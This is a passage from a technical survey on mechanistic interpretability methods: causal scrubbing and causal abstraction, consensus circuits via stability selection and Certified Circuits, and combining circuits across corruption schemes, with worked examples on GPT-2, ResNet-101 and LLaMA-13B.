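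Shlegeris replied in the comments on the post by Scheurer and colleagues that causal scrubbing computes one particularly demanding prediction of a hypothesis, that making all the allowed swaps won't change the average. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so passing doesn't prove a hypothesis right. Failing is more informative, because it is hard to see how a hypothesis could be right if swaps it allows change the result. Shlegeris regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to get a prediction to check against the facts.

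One remedy is to compare the original and scrubbed losses on each example before averaging, for instance by taking the mean absolute difference. In the example with the added 2, half the runs change the error by 2, so this measure is 1.0 instead of zero. In the XOR example it is 0.5. *Interpretability science* recommends squared differences for the same reason. Redwood's researchers also began to look at losses on individual examples.

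This remedy brings back the problem of noise. An explanation may capture everything systematic in the model's behaviour and still score poorly because it doesn't reproduce random errors. Shlegeris gave this as a reason to keep comparing averages. Another commenter replied that an explanation is incomplete if it misses part of the computation, even if that part has no net effect on the dataset being used. For example, a leftover circuit that memorised some training data might be harmless on one dataset but cause errors on another. Shlegeris's position is reasonable for claims about average loss on a fixed dataset. The other commenter's point seems stronger if the claim is about which mechanisms the model contains, because comparing averages can't distinguish noise from a mechanism whose effects happen to cancel.

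Shlegeris suggested letting an adversary choose which of the allowed swaps to make. He thought this was equivalent to letting the adversary add details to the hypothesis, so that it allows fewer swaps, and then running causal scrubbing as usual. In the XOR example, the adversary allows swaps between 00 and 10, where the model was right, and forbids them between 01 and 11, where it was wrong. The average error rises from 0.50 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis. This approach also deals with the misleading gain in the parenthesis study, since an adversary could require the terms to be drawn together.

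However, adding details doesn't help in the example with the added 2. Whatever groups the adversary creates, the algorithm draws replacements at random within each group, so changes from +1 to −1 remain as common as changes from −1 to +1, and the average error stays at 2.0. Another commenter proposed a stricter version, in which the adversary picks the single worst replacement. Always using +1 as the last number gives an error of 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest, for an average of 3.0. According to a further comment, though, a worst case may give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

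### Hypotheses that no swap can separate

Quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms, but they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. If a single node of the interpretation stands for "sort the list", causal scrubbing can't show which algorithm the model uses, and changing how the results are averaged wouldn't help. A more detailed interpretation could distinguish them. If it gave each step of quicksort its own node, a model that used mergesort should fail the test.

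Scheurer and colleagues warn that this is easy to forget when one way of computing something seems obvious. Equivalence also depends on the dataset. For positive numbers, "the first is greater than the second" and "the first divided by the second is greater than 1" always agree. For −2 and −4 they disagree, since −2 is greater than −4 but their ratio is 0.5. A dataset of positive numbers could therefore support both descriptions equally well, even though only one would predict what the model does with negative numbers.

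### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, while a related approach, causal abstraction, also makes swaps that should change it. The basic tool of causal abstraction is the interchange intervention, which on a neural network is activation patching between two real inputs. The model runs on the base input, with an activation taken from its run on the source input. Researchers make the matching change in the interpretation, then check whether the network and the interpretation give the same output.

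In the earlier example, we could use (8, 0, 4) as the base input and patch in A from (1, 6, 7). A should now signal "false", because 1 is not greater than 3. B still signals "false" because of the 0 in the base input. The interpretation therefore predicts that the output will change from "true" to "false", and if the model still outputs "true", the hypothesis is wrong. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A should signal different values on the two inputs.

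In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues (2025) restate causal scrubbing as a set of recursive interchange interventions on every connection in the network. They point out that the method uses the interpretation only to select source inputs and never intervenes on it. In their framework, causal scrubbing therefore tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, but doesn't establish that changing a variable in the interpretation has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the model.

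Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in causal abstraction, is also less prone to cancellation. It is the share of interventions for which the model and the interpretation give the same output, so a mistake on one input can't offset a mistake on another. In the XOR example, the model returns the first bit and the interpretation returns the second, so they disagree on 01 and 10 even without a swap.

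Causal scrubbing is the more demanding test in another respect, because its tree lets two later components receive different versions of the same head's output in a single run. Ordinary interchange interventions on the original graph can't do this. Using different versions can expose a connection that the hypothesis wrongly treats as unimportant. The two approaches can use the same interpretation and correspondence if the interpretation produces an output comparable with the model's. A researcher who has already written these down for causal scrubbing therefore needs little extra work to add swaps that should change the answer.

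## Keeping the components that recur across runs

Causal scrubbing tests a circuit that a researcher has already chosen. If the discovery procedure returns a slightly different circuit each time, the researcher first has to decide which version to test. One solution is to run the procedure many times and keep the components that appear in most of the resulting circuits.

A vote across runs is easiest to interpret when the behaviour, the corruption scheme and the output measure stay fixed, and only the sample of prompts or a technical setting changes. A component that appears in only some runs is then probably sensitive to noise or to that setting, rather than to a change in what the experiment measures.

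### Inclusion frequency

The consensus circuit contains every edge whose inclusion frequency, the share of runs that select it, reaches a chosen threshold t. The number of runs matters as much as the threshold. If an edge needs a majority of three runs, one that the procedure selects on 80% of samples passes about 90% of the time, but one selected on 20% still passes about 10% of the time. With tens of thousands of candidate edges, that could let in a lot of noise. With 100 runs, the standard error of a frequency near 0.9 is only 0.03.

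A vote also discards the size of each edge's effect. An edge that ranks last in every circuit has a frequency of 1, while one that ranks first in 80% of the circuits and is absent from the rest has a frequency of 0.8.

### Stability selection

The threshold rule comes from statistics. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to identify which variables are related to an outcome when variables far outnumber observations. They draw a random half of the data, run any selection method on it, repeat this about 100 times, and keep the variables whose selection frequency reaches the threshold. Half-samples behave much like bootstrap samples but take less computation.

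They illustrated the method with the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They left six genes intact and shuffled the others' values across samples, so that only those six could be informative. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, made three of the six stand out from the shuffled genes. With selection frequencies, at least four stood out.

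The method also comes with a limit on mistakes. If each run selects q of N candidates on average, the expected number of irrelevant variables in the final set, V, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \leq \frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,N}.$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. At a threshold of 0.9, the expected number of false edges is at most one when each run selects a circuit of 161 edges. This bound grows with the square of the circuit size, so it rises to about 4 with 325 edges per run (1% of the model) and to about 406 with 3,249 edges.

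Meinshausen and Bühlmann need two assumptions for this result. The first, a mild one, is that the selection method is no worse than random guessing at separating relevant from irrelevant variables. The second is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the probabilities of the possible selections. They admit the second is stronger than one would like. Exchangeability is hard to defend for a transformer, because some irrelevant edges have much noisier scores than others, and requiring circuits to be connected favours edges that complete a path.

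*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions. Its method splits the data into two random halves, runs the selection on each, and repeats with new splits. The numerical bound is the same, but it now limits the expected number of variables in the final set whose true chance of selection on a half-sample is at most q/N, the average over all candidates. For circuits of 161 edges, the consensus should therefore contain, on average, at most one edge that the procedure selects no more often than random choice would.

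The bound defines mistakes by an edge's chance of selection, not by whether the model uses the edge. If EAP overestimates an irrelevant edge on every sample, that edge has a high chance of selection, so the bound doesn't count it as a mistake. Shah and Samworth accept this limit because, in their view, we can only expect a vote to find what the underlying procedure usually selects.

The bound is also useless when there are few candidates. Suppose a researcher votes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 small instead of its edges, selecting six layers per run and using a threshold of 0.6. The bound then allows 15 false layers, which is more than the model has. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a tool for analysing DNA and RNA sequences that uses Shah and Samworth's version of the bound and warns users when the number of candidates makes it uninformative.

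### Interchangeable components

Voting can reject every member of a group that the model depends on. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) studies data in which several variables are noisy copies of one important hidden quantity. The lasso tends to pick one copy per run, roughly at random, so with ten copies, each is selected in about 10% of runs. In the paper's simulation, many variables with weak effects of their own ranked above the copies, although any one copy would have predicted the outcome better.

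Circuit discovery can have the same problem when it removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does. If either of two heads can supply the right name, ACDC can remove one with little effect on the output, and the other then becomes essential. If small differences between samples determine which one is removed, each head may appear in only half the circuits, and a threshold of 0.9 excludes both. EAP is less prone to this because it scores every edge separately.

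Faletto and Bien's remedy is to count the share of runs that select at least one member of a group. Counted as a group, the two heads would have a frequency of 1. The researcher has to define the groups before looking at the votes, for example from earlier evidence that certain heads copy names, because grouping components afterwards would make it easy to find a combination that passes.

### Certified Circuits

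Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a vote to guarantee that small changes to the dataset can't reverse a decision about a component. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p, and run the discovery algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
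3. Put a component in the circuit if its inclusion probability is above t, and rule it out if its exclusion probability is above t. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The 1,000 runs only estimate these probabilities, so the method decides a component's status only if a statistical test supports it, with a correction for testing thousands of components at once. The guarantee then holds with 99.9% confidence for up to r edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one example:

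$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed the formula in *RS-Del* to stop attackers from disguising malicious software by editing a few bytes. In the easiest case to follow, someone replaces r examples. Random deletion removes all r of them in a share $p^r$ of the runs, so the edit can change the result in at most $1 - p^r$ of the runs, whatever the algorithm does. A component with a vote share above t therefore keeps a majority as long as $t - (1 - p^r)$ is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

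With t = 0.9 and p = 0.9, log 0.6 / log 0.9 is 4.85, so r is 4. Four edits can lower a vote share of 0.9 to no less than 0.556, but five could lower it to 0.490. The price is that each run sees only about a tenth of the data. Raising t helps little, since even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only 6 at this deletion rate. Larger radii need more deletion:

| Threshold t | Deletion probability p | Radius r | Average examples per run |
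|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 20 of 50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 4 | 10 of 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 5 of 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 59 | 1 of 100 |

Anani and colleagues' proof shows only that the majority can't flip within the radius, which is slightly weaker than their theorem's claim that every decision stays the same. In the example with t = 0.9, a component's inclusion rate could fall from just above 0.9 to 0.56 after four edits. Most runs would still include the component, but a researcher who repeated the procedure on the edited dataset would abstain on it and get a smaller circuit.

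### What the certified circuits achieved

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, by finding a separate circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They used 50 ordinary photographs per class and the settings in the first row of the table above, then set all channels outside the circuit to zero. They compared the method with a single run of the same discovery algorithm. Circuit sizes are shares of the network's 3,840 channels, at the size where each method was most accurate.

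| Test images | Full network | Single run: accuracy (size) | Certified: accuracy (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O (anomalous objects) | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

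Averaging over many runs explains only part of the gain, and the stricter threshold also helped. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs beat the single run but did much worse than the certified circuits. For the class "digital watch", the channels on which the method abstained responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear alongside watches. The gains were much smaller on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the two methods' best accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points.

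However, these accuracies don't measure faithfulness. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that made the network answer "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time. The circuits may isolate useful evidence for a class, but they don't reproduce what the network does with those images.

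The GPT-2 small results are easier to compare with the rest of the circuit literature. Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG with 100 prompts for each of three tasks: IOI, a version of IOI with longer prompts, and a variant of greater-than. On new prompts of the same kind, single-run and certified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones kept fewer edges: 12.9% instead of 30% on IOI, 12.5% instead of 20% on the longer version, and 1% instead of 4% on greater-than. With distracting clauses added to the longer IOI prompts, accuracy was 79% for the full model, 85% for the single-run circuit, and 91% for the certified circuit, which was almost the same size as the single-run one.

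The reductions in circuit size may be somewhat overstated, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of t and p for each task and reported the most accurate, breaking ties in favour of the smaller circuit. The method is still fast enough to try. Storing each example's scores and reusing them in every run kept the total time for a ResNet-101 circuit to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

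### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers edits to a dataset, but not a new corruption scheme. Each GPT-2 example pairs a clean prompt with its counterfactual, and each task uses one rule to produce the counterfactuals. Switching to another rule would change all 100 examples, far more than even a radius of 59 allows. Enlarging the radius wouldn't help much, because no run uses counterfactuals from the other scheme.

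Heavy deletion also changes what the vote across runs measures. At p = 0.99, a dataset of 100 prompts leaves one prompt per run on average, and none in about 37% of runs. The vote then roughly measures how many prompts would each lead to a component being selected if used alone, whereas the usual procedure tests whether the component's average effect is large.

Runs with one pair each and runs with several can give opposite answers. Component D in the invented IOI example has an effect of +0.6 on half the pairs and −0.6 on the rest. Suppose each run keeps components whose average effect has an absolute value of at least 0.5. With one pair per run, every run selects D. With ten pairs per run, a run selects D only if all ten effects have the same sign, which happens about 0.2% of the time. If even one differs, the average has an absolute value of at most 0.48. At t = 0.9, the method would therefore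 include D in the circuit with one pair per run and exclude it with ten.

Component E, which has an effect of 0.9 on 5% of pairs and none elsewhere, does poorly in both cases. With one pair per run, 95% of runs exclude it, so the method rules it out with high confidence. That result is stable, but it shows only that E is irrelevant to most prompts. A researcher making a claim about rare behaviour should look separately at the prompts where such a component appears.

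### Voting over analysis settings

A vote can also cover different analysis settings on the same data. One reason to do this is that settings often change a circuit more than the sample does. A frequency across samples estimates something about the source of the prompts, but settings have no comparable source. The frequencies across settings therefore depend on which ones the researcher chose to include.

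Of the circuits from Mahale's 7,561 usable combinations of settings for IOI, 47.9% lay mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers, so no location had a majority. The planned grid gave each of four evaluation metrics a quarter of the combinations, but many combinations produced no circuit that met the size rule, and one metric ended up with 52% of the usable ones. A simple vote would have unintentionally given that metric more weight than the other three together.

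*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) takes a vote across a much narrower set of choices, the thresholds for pruning a single prompt's attribution graph. The graph's nodes are features that a separately trained model extracts from the network's activations, and its edges are estimates of the features' direct effects on one another. *CIRCUS* prunes the same graph several times with different node and edge thresholds and keeps only the edges that remain every time.

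Taking a consensus across settings adds nothing if the settings are nested, meaning that each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep. Suppose three settings keep the edges {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The consensus is {a}, the same as the strictest setting's result. The frequencies of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 only show how strict a threshold each edge passes, which its original score already showed. With three nested settings, Parekh's consensus equalled the result of one setting on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

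The solution is to make one threshold stricter while loosening the other. One setting might keep few nodes but most of the edges between them, while another keeps many nodes but fewer edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single view on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts. It is worth checking whether the consensus matches a single view in any vote over settings, including votes over circuit sizes, because the top 100 edges in a fixed ranking always lie within the top 200.

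Parekh found some evidence that the consensus matters causally. Patching every node in the union from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer. Patching only the consensus nodes moved it 57% as far, and patching an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. However, an edge's stability correlated only weakly with the estimated effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.29). That test used 20 prompts and three settings, so an edge's frequency could take only three values, which may have weakened the correlation.

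The best single setting for each prompt also beat the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts. Choosing that setting isn't a practical alternative, because researchers can identify it only in hindsight. But the results show that requiring agreement between settings can discard useful edges that a well-chosen setting would keep.

### Stable mistakes

Recurrence shows that a result is stable under the variation the researcher tried, but not that it is correct, because every run can share the same error. If an edge's gradient is zero throughout the path between two inputs, EAP-IG will give it a score of zero on every sample, even if patching the edge would change the output. Its inclusion frequency will then be zero, and Certified Circuits would rule it out with high confidence.

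Selecting for stability can make circuits less faithful. When Nikankin and colleagues filtered out edges with inconsistent signs, the circuits moved further from the full model's behaviour in four of six cases. Their filter is also less strict than it looks. They average an edge's scores in each of 10 bootstrap samples, then keep the edge if a 95% interval around the overall mean lies on one side of a cutoff. If the cutoff is zero and the averages are normally distributed, an edge can pass when only about 73% of the samples agree on its sign. With 100 samples, 58% would be enough, because the interval narrows as the number of samples grows. A vote with a fixed threshold avoids this problem, since extra runs make the frequencies more precise without reducing the share of runs that must agree.

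To check for mistakes that all the runs share, a researcher has to use a different method from the one used in the runs. Exact patching on new pairs can test the edges that passed the vote. Including a random sample of the rejected edges also lets the check find edges that were wrongly excluded.

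## Union and intersection across corruption schemes

Votes across runs are harder to interpret when the runs use different corruption schemes. A component may be absent from some circuits only because the contrast between the original and corrupted inputs doesn't involve it. Mueller and colleagues note that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, so it matters how a researcher combines circuits from different schemes.

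### What each combination means

A researcher who reports the intersection claims that each of its components matters under every contrast tried. One who reports the union claims only that each component matters under at least one contrast, and one who reports a majority circuit claims that each matters under more than half.

Adding a scheme can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, and can enlarge the union but never shrink it. The majority circuit can change in either direction. In the invented IOI example, a cut-off of 0.5 on the signed means gives the circuits {A, C} for scheme 1, {B, C} for scheme 2 and {C} for scheme 3:

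| Schemes combined | Intersection | Majority | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| 1 and 2 | {C} | {C} | {A, B, C} |
| 1, 2 and 3 | {C} | {C} | {A, B, C} |
| 1, 2, 3 and two near-copies of 1 | {C} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} |

The last row shows a weakness of majority rules. A enters the circuit only because someone included three versions of the same contrast. Adding near-copies of a contrast doesn't change the intersection or the union, apart from sampling noise.

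With a fixed cut-off, a component is in the union if its largest mean across schemes passes, and in the intersection if its smallest mean does. D and E are in neither because averaging within each scheme brings their effects below the cut-off.

Suppose A tracks the order of the names, B tracks which names they are, and C uses both signals to write the answer. The intersection keeps C but drops A and B, which supply the information C uses. This is likely to happen in real models too, because a component close to the output responds to almost anything that affects the answer, while an earlier one may respond to only one property of the prompt.

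The intersection may not work as a circuit. If a researcher tests {C} under scheme 1, A lies outside the circuit and takes its counterfactual value, which alone lowers the logit difference by 0.8. Intersecting sets of edges can also leave the result disconnected from the input. If scheme 1 selects the path from the input through A and C to the output, and scheme 2 selects the path through B and C, they share only the edge from C to the output.

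One unsuitable scheme can also distort either result. Suppose a researcher adds a scheme that changes only a comma, and no component's effect reaches the cut-off. The scheme's circuit is then empty, and so is the intersection. If the researcher keeps the top 100 edges under every scheme, the comma scheme adds 100 edges with negligible effects to the union. It is therefore worth checking that each scheme changes the model's behaviour, or at least some component's effect, before combining its circuit with the others.

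The union can be much larger than the intersection. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise and token replacement on the greater-than task, the union would contain more than three times as many heads as the intersection.

### AND gates, OR gates and sums

Redundancy gives another reason for circuits to disagree. Take a component with two inputs, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. It might need both inputs (an AND gate), need either one (an OR gate), or add them up. Patching one input at a time gives these results:

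| Component | Noising: start from (1, 1), set one input to 0 | Denoising: start from (0, 0), set one input to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
| OR | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Sum | output falls from 2 to 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |

Each direction misses a different gate, so the intersection of the two circuits keeps only the sum, while the union keeps everything.

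Denoising is noising with the clean and counterfactual prompts exchanged, so the direction of patching is part of the contrast. With some contrasts, neither direction reveals a gate's inputs. Suppose one scheme changes only the first input of an OR gate, from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and another changes only the second. The gate outputs 1 throughout, so the union of results from all four experiments is empty. Matched pairs that change one property at a time can therefore miss this kind of redundancy completely.

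In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built these gates into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and tested the discovery methods ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning on it. EdgePruning learns a weight for every edge and removes the edges with low weights. With noising, all three methods found both inputs of the AND gate and of the sum (the paper's "ADDER gate"). For the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning each found one input, and EAP found neither. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were swapped.

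EAP misses the OR gate because it takes the gradient on the clean input, where the gradient is zero. If x is the sum of the two heads' outputs, the gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The clean input gives x = 2, where the output is flat. Changing the corruption scheme doesn't change the gradient there, so a union over any number of schemes would still miss the gate. Denoising instead takes the gradient at x = 0, where it is nonzero.

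Chen and colleagues then ran each method in both directions on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did, so their ADDER edges are exactly the intersection. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the output changed. As the labels predict, removing a second AND edge added little to the damage from removing one, removing a single OR edge did little harm, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

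The edges that an intersection would discard also seem to have recognisable roles. When Chen and colleagues compared the ACDC results with the hand-built IOI circuit, OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one later head, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which is one reason to use the intersection. But the three kinds of edge were about equally common in the ACDC circuits, so keeping only the ADDER edges would discard roughly two-thirds of the circuit.

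The labels depend on the two circuits having similar sizes. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and these look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the fewest signs of mislabelling when the sizes were about equal. They therefore gave both circuits the same number of edges. Circuit size also matters when intersecting circuits from different corruption schemes, since a component may be missing from the intersection only because one of the circuits was small.

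Chen and colleagues also propose a way to find all three kinds of gate in one circuit. For ACDC and EAP, they add each edge's noising and denoising scores, and for EdgePruning, they average the two sets of learned weights. The result isn't a union, because they fix the total number of edges. In the table above, an input to an AND or OR gate has a total effect of 1 and an input to an ADDER has a total effect of 2, so a small circuit would still fill up with ADDER edges first. For EAP, adding the scores is equivalent, up to a factor of two, to averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path that EAP-IG follows, so researchers who use EAP-IG already get some of the same benefit.

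The experiments covered circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, greater-than and an agreement task. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so fewer working backups remained in the model. Combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by about 90 with EdgePruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. These improvements are small, since two circuits of that size can disagree on up to 2,000 edges.

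Combining circuits clearly improved faithfulness only for EAP, the method that misses OR gates entirely. For the other two methods, the combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuit is better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But a circuit can be faithful with only one input to each OR gate, so finding the other inputs was unlikely to improve faithfulness.

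### Fitting one set of components to several contrasts

A researcher can search for one set of components that behaves as expected under every contrast, instead of finding a circuit for each contrast and combining the results. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* to find where LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model, retrieves the value of a variable in an arithmetic problem. They hypothesized that some components copy the value of x to the last position of the prompt, where later components combine it with the value of y.

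They wrote down two requirements for these components, each with its own counterfactual dataset and expected output:

- **Value dependence:** the counterfactual prompt gives x a different value. Patching the components should change the model's answer to the counterfactual prompt's answer.
- **Operation invariance:** the counterfactual prompt swaps addition and subtraction. Patching should leave the original answer unchanged, because the value of x is the same in both prompts.

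Each example consists of an original prompt o, an alternative prompt a and a target answer t. The search minimises the sum of the average losses for the two datasets:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{(o,a,t) \in d} \mathcal{L}(o, a, t).$$

Each component has a weight w between 0 and 1, and its patched activation is $w v + (1-w) v_a$, where v is its value in the current run and $v_a$ is its value on the alternative prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with a penalty for patching many components. Each weight is then rounded to 0 (patch) or 1 (leave alone). The search covered 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks and used 90 training examples.

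The results on separate test examples show why both requirements are necessary. Only the first digit of the answer had to be right.

| Requirements used | Components patched | Value dependence | Operation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 18% | 91% |
| Value dependence only | 10 | 93% | 11% |
| Both | 10 | 84% | 82% |

Patching no components satisfies operation invariance, and patching the components that write the final answer satisfies value dependence. With value dependence alone, the search selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers. With both requirements, it selected nine attention heads, mostly from the middle of the model, and one MLP block. The two sets share only that MLP block. The set found with both requirements also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data, scoring 84% for value dependence and 91% for operation invariance.

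An intersection would probably have given the opposite answer. Components that write the final answer matter both when x changes and when the operation changes, so they would be in both circuits, while heads that only copy x would be in one. Davies and colleagues were looking for components that matter under one contrast but not the other, which is closer to a set difference. In the invented example, requiring an effect under scheme 1 and none under scheme 2 selects A and excludes C, the only component in the intersection.

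The method patches all the chosen components at once, so it can find both inputs to an OR gate. It is weaker on AND gates because, if changing either input is enough to produce the target answer, the penalty on size favours keeping only one.

It also requires the researcher to predict the right output for every counterfactual before starting, so it suits testing a definite hypothesis better than open-ended exploration. Adding the losses again raises the problem of how to weight them, since a good fit to one dataset can offset a poor fit to another. Reporting the accuracy for each requirement separately, as Davies and colleagues do, exposes such a trade-off.

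*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) later used the method, under the name Desiderata-based Component Masking, to study how models keep track of entities in a text. The paper recommends this method over patching components one at a time because masking can find groups of components that work together. However, it trains a separate set of weights for each requirement, so it doesn't repeat the step that mattered most in the arithmetic experiment.

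### How much direct testing exists

Some researchers have compared circuits found under different corruption schemes, but published experiments that build the union or intersection of those circuits and measure how well it works are hard to find. Most voting methods combine circuits across something other than corruption schemes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, finds a circuit for every prompt and keeps the components that appear in a given share of those circuits, but uses one corruption strategy for each task.

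The closest comparison comes from a model of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how ESM-3 fills in a hidden amino acid when the segment that contains it appears twice in the chain. The model can look up the answer in the other copy, so every corruption scheme damages that copy. Pomerants and colleagues compared four schemes:

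- replacing every amino acid with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution
- replacing half of them with very unlikely substitutes
- shuffling their order
- hiding them all

Of the schemes compared, evolutionary substitutes needed the smallest circuits to reach 85% faithfulness. The larger circuits from the other schemes contained most of the same components, especially when the two copies were similar but not identical. Circuits found under one scheme were also about as faithful when tested under the others. Shuffling recovered 83% of the individual neurons found with evolutionary substitutes, and 73.5% of those that respond to biological properties such as amino-acid similarity.

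Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of scheme affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it identifies. This is encouraging, but all four schemes were designed to remove the same thing, the usable second copy, so they are more like four versions of scheme 1 in the invented example than like schemes 1 and 2. Intersecting the circuits would also have added little, because they were nearly nested and the result would have been most of the smallest circuit.

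Parekh compares a strict intersection with a union across settings for pruning a single prompt's attribution graph. For a fair comparison, he trimmed the union to its most influential edges so that it was the same size as the intersection. The intersection matched the full model's output better on 17 of 20 prompts. The mean KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of output probabilities differ, was 0.001 for the intersection and 0.40 for the trimmed union. A few prompts on which the union failed badly account for most of that gap. This result supports using intersections to filter out the effects of arbitrary settings, but it doesn't show that they work across corruption schemes, where a component can be absent from a circuit for good reason.

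A direct test would build the union and the intersection from, say, three schemes and measure the faithfulness of both under a fourth. It should compare them at equal sizes, since a union has an advantage because it contains more components. The size of the intersection alone would be weak evidence about whether the model works differently under different schemes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term strong circuit non-uniqueness for cases where two circuits perform a task almost as well as the full model but share few edges. In such cases, two schemes could produce a small intersection even if the model worked the same way under both.

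### When agreement is evidence

The main argument for an intersection is that a component selected under several schemes is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. Levins (1966) wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that every mathematical model of a population makes artificial assumptions, but if several models with different assumptions lead to a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any of them.

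In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) notes that if m independent lines of support each fail with probability $p_0$, they all fail with probability $p_0^m$, whereas a process that needs all m steps to work succeeds with probability only $(1-p_0)^m$. The first formula applies to irrelevant edges in an intersection, since one is included only if every scheme wrongly selects it. The second applies to relevant edges, which are kept only if no scheme misses them.

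Suppose that each scheme selects an irrelevant edge 1% of the time and misses a relevant one 20% of the time. In GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges, nearly all of them irrelevant, each circuit contains about 325 false edges. With three schemes and independent errors, the combinations compare as follows:

| | Expected false edges | Relevant edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme | 325 | 80% |
| Intersection of three | 0.03 | 51% |
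| Union of three | 965 | 99% |

The intersection excludes almost all false edges only if the schemes' false selections are independent. If half of each scheme's false selections come from a cause that affects all three schemes, the intersection contains about 162 false edges instead of 0.03. Adding more schemes would barely reduce that number. Wimsatt warned that wrongly assuming independence leads to "illusory robustness".

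Levins gave an example in which two models of population growth both implied that a species able to multiply faster would have a smaller average population. They agreed because, in both models, a high growth rate also had the unintended effect of making an overlarge population crash faster. Adding a term for extra predation to the simpler model could reverse the result.

Orzack and Sober (1993) rejected the general argument in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to *Robustness Analysis*, a later defence of the method, they saw it as a form of confirmation without empirical evidence that works only in unusual circumstances. The first objection is weaker against activation patching, because each run is an experiment on the network and not just a deduction from assumptions. The second still applies, because the experiments may share errors.

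Visibly different methods don't guarantee independent evidence. Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being independent enough to support a robustness argument. *The epistemic value of independent lies* goes further, arguing that defences based on probabilistic independence fail in most, if not all, cases where the evidence comes from models.

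Different corruption schemes can share many errors because they usually use the same clean prompts, output measure and discovery method. If the output measure compares the right answer with an unsuitable wrong one, a component that affects only that wrong answer may be selected under every scheme. Agreement between noise and token replacement is still useful, because it makes a component's score less likely to come from the unnatural activations that noise produces. It doesn't rule out an error in the gradient estimates, which would affect both circuits. It is safer to list the errors that differ between the schemes than to multiply probabilities as if all errors were independent.

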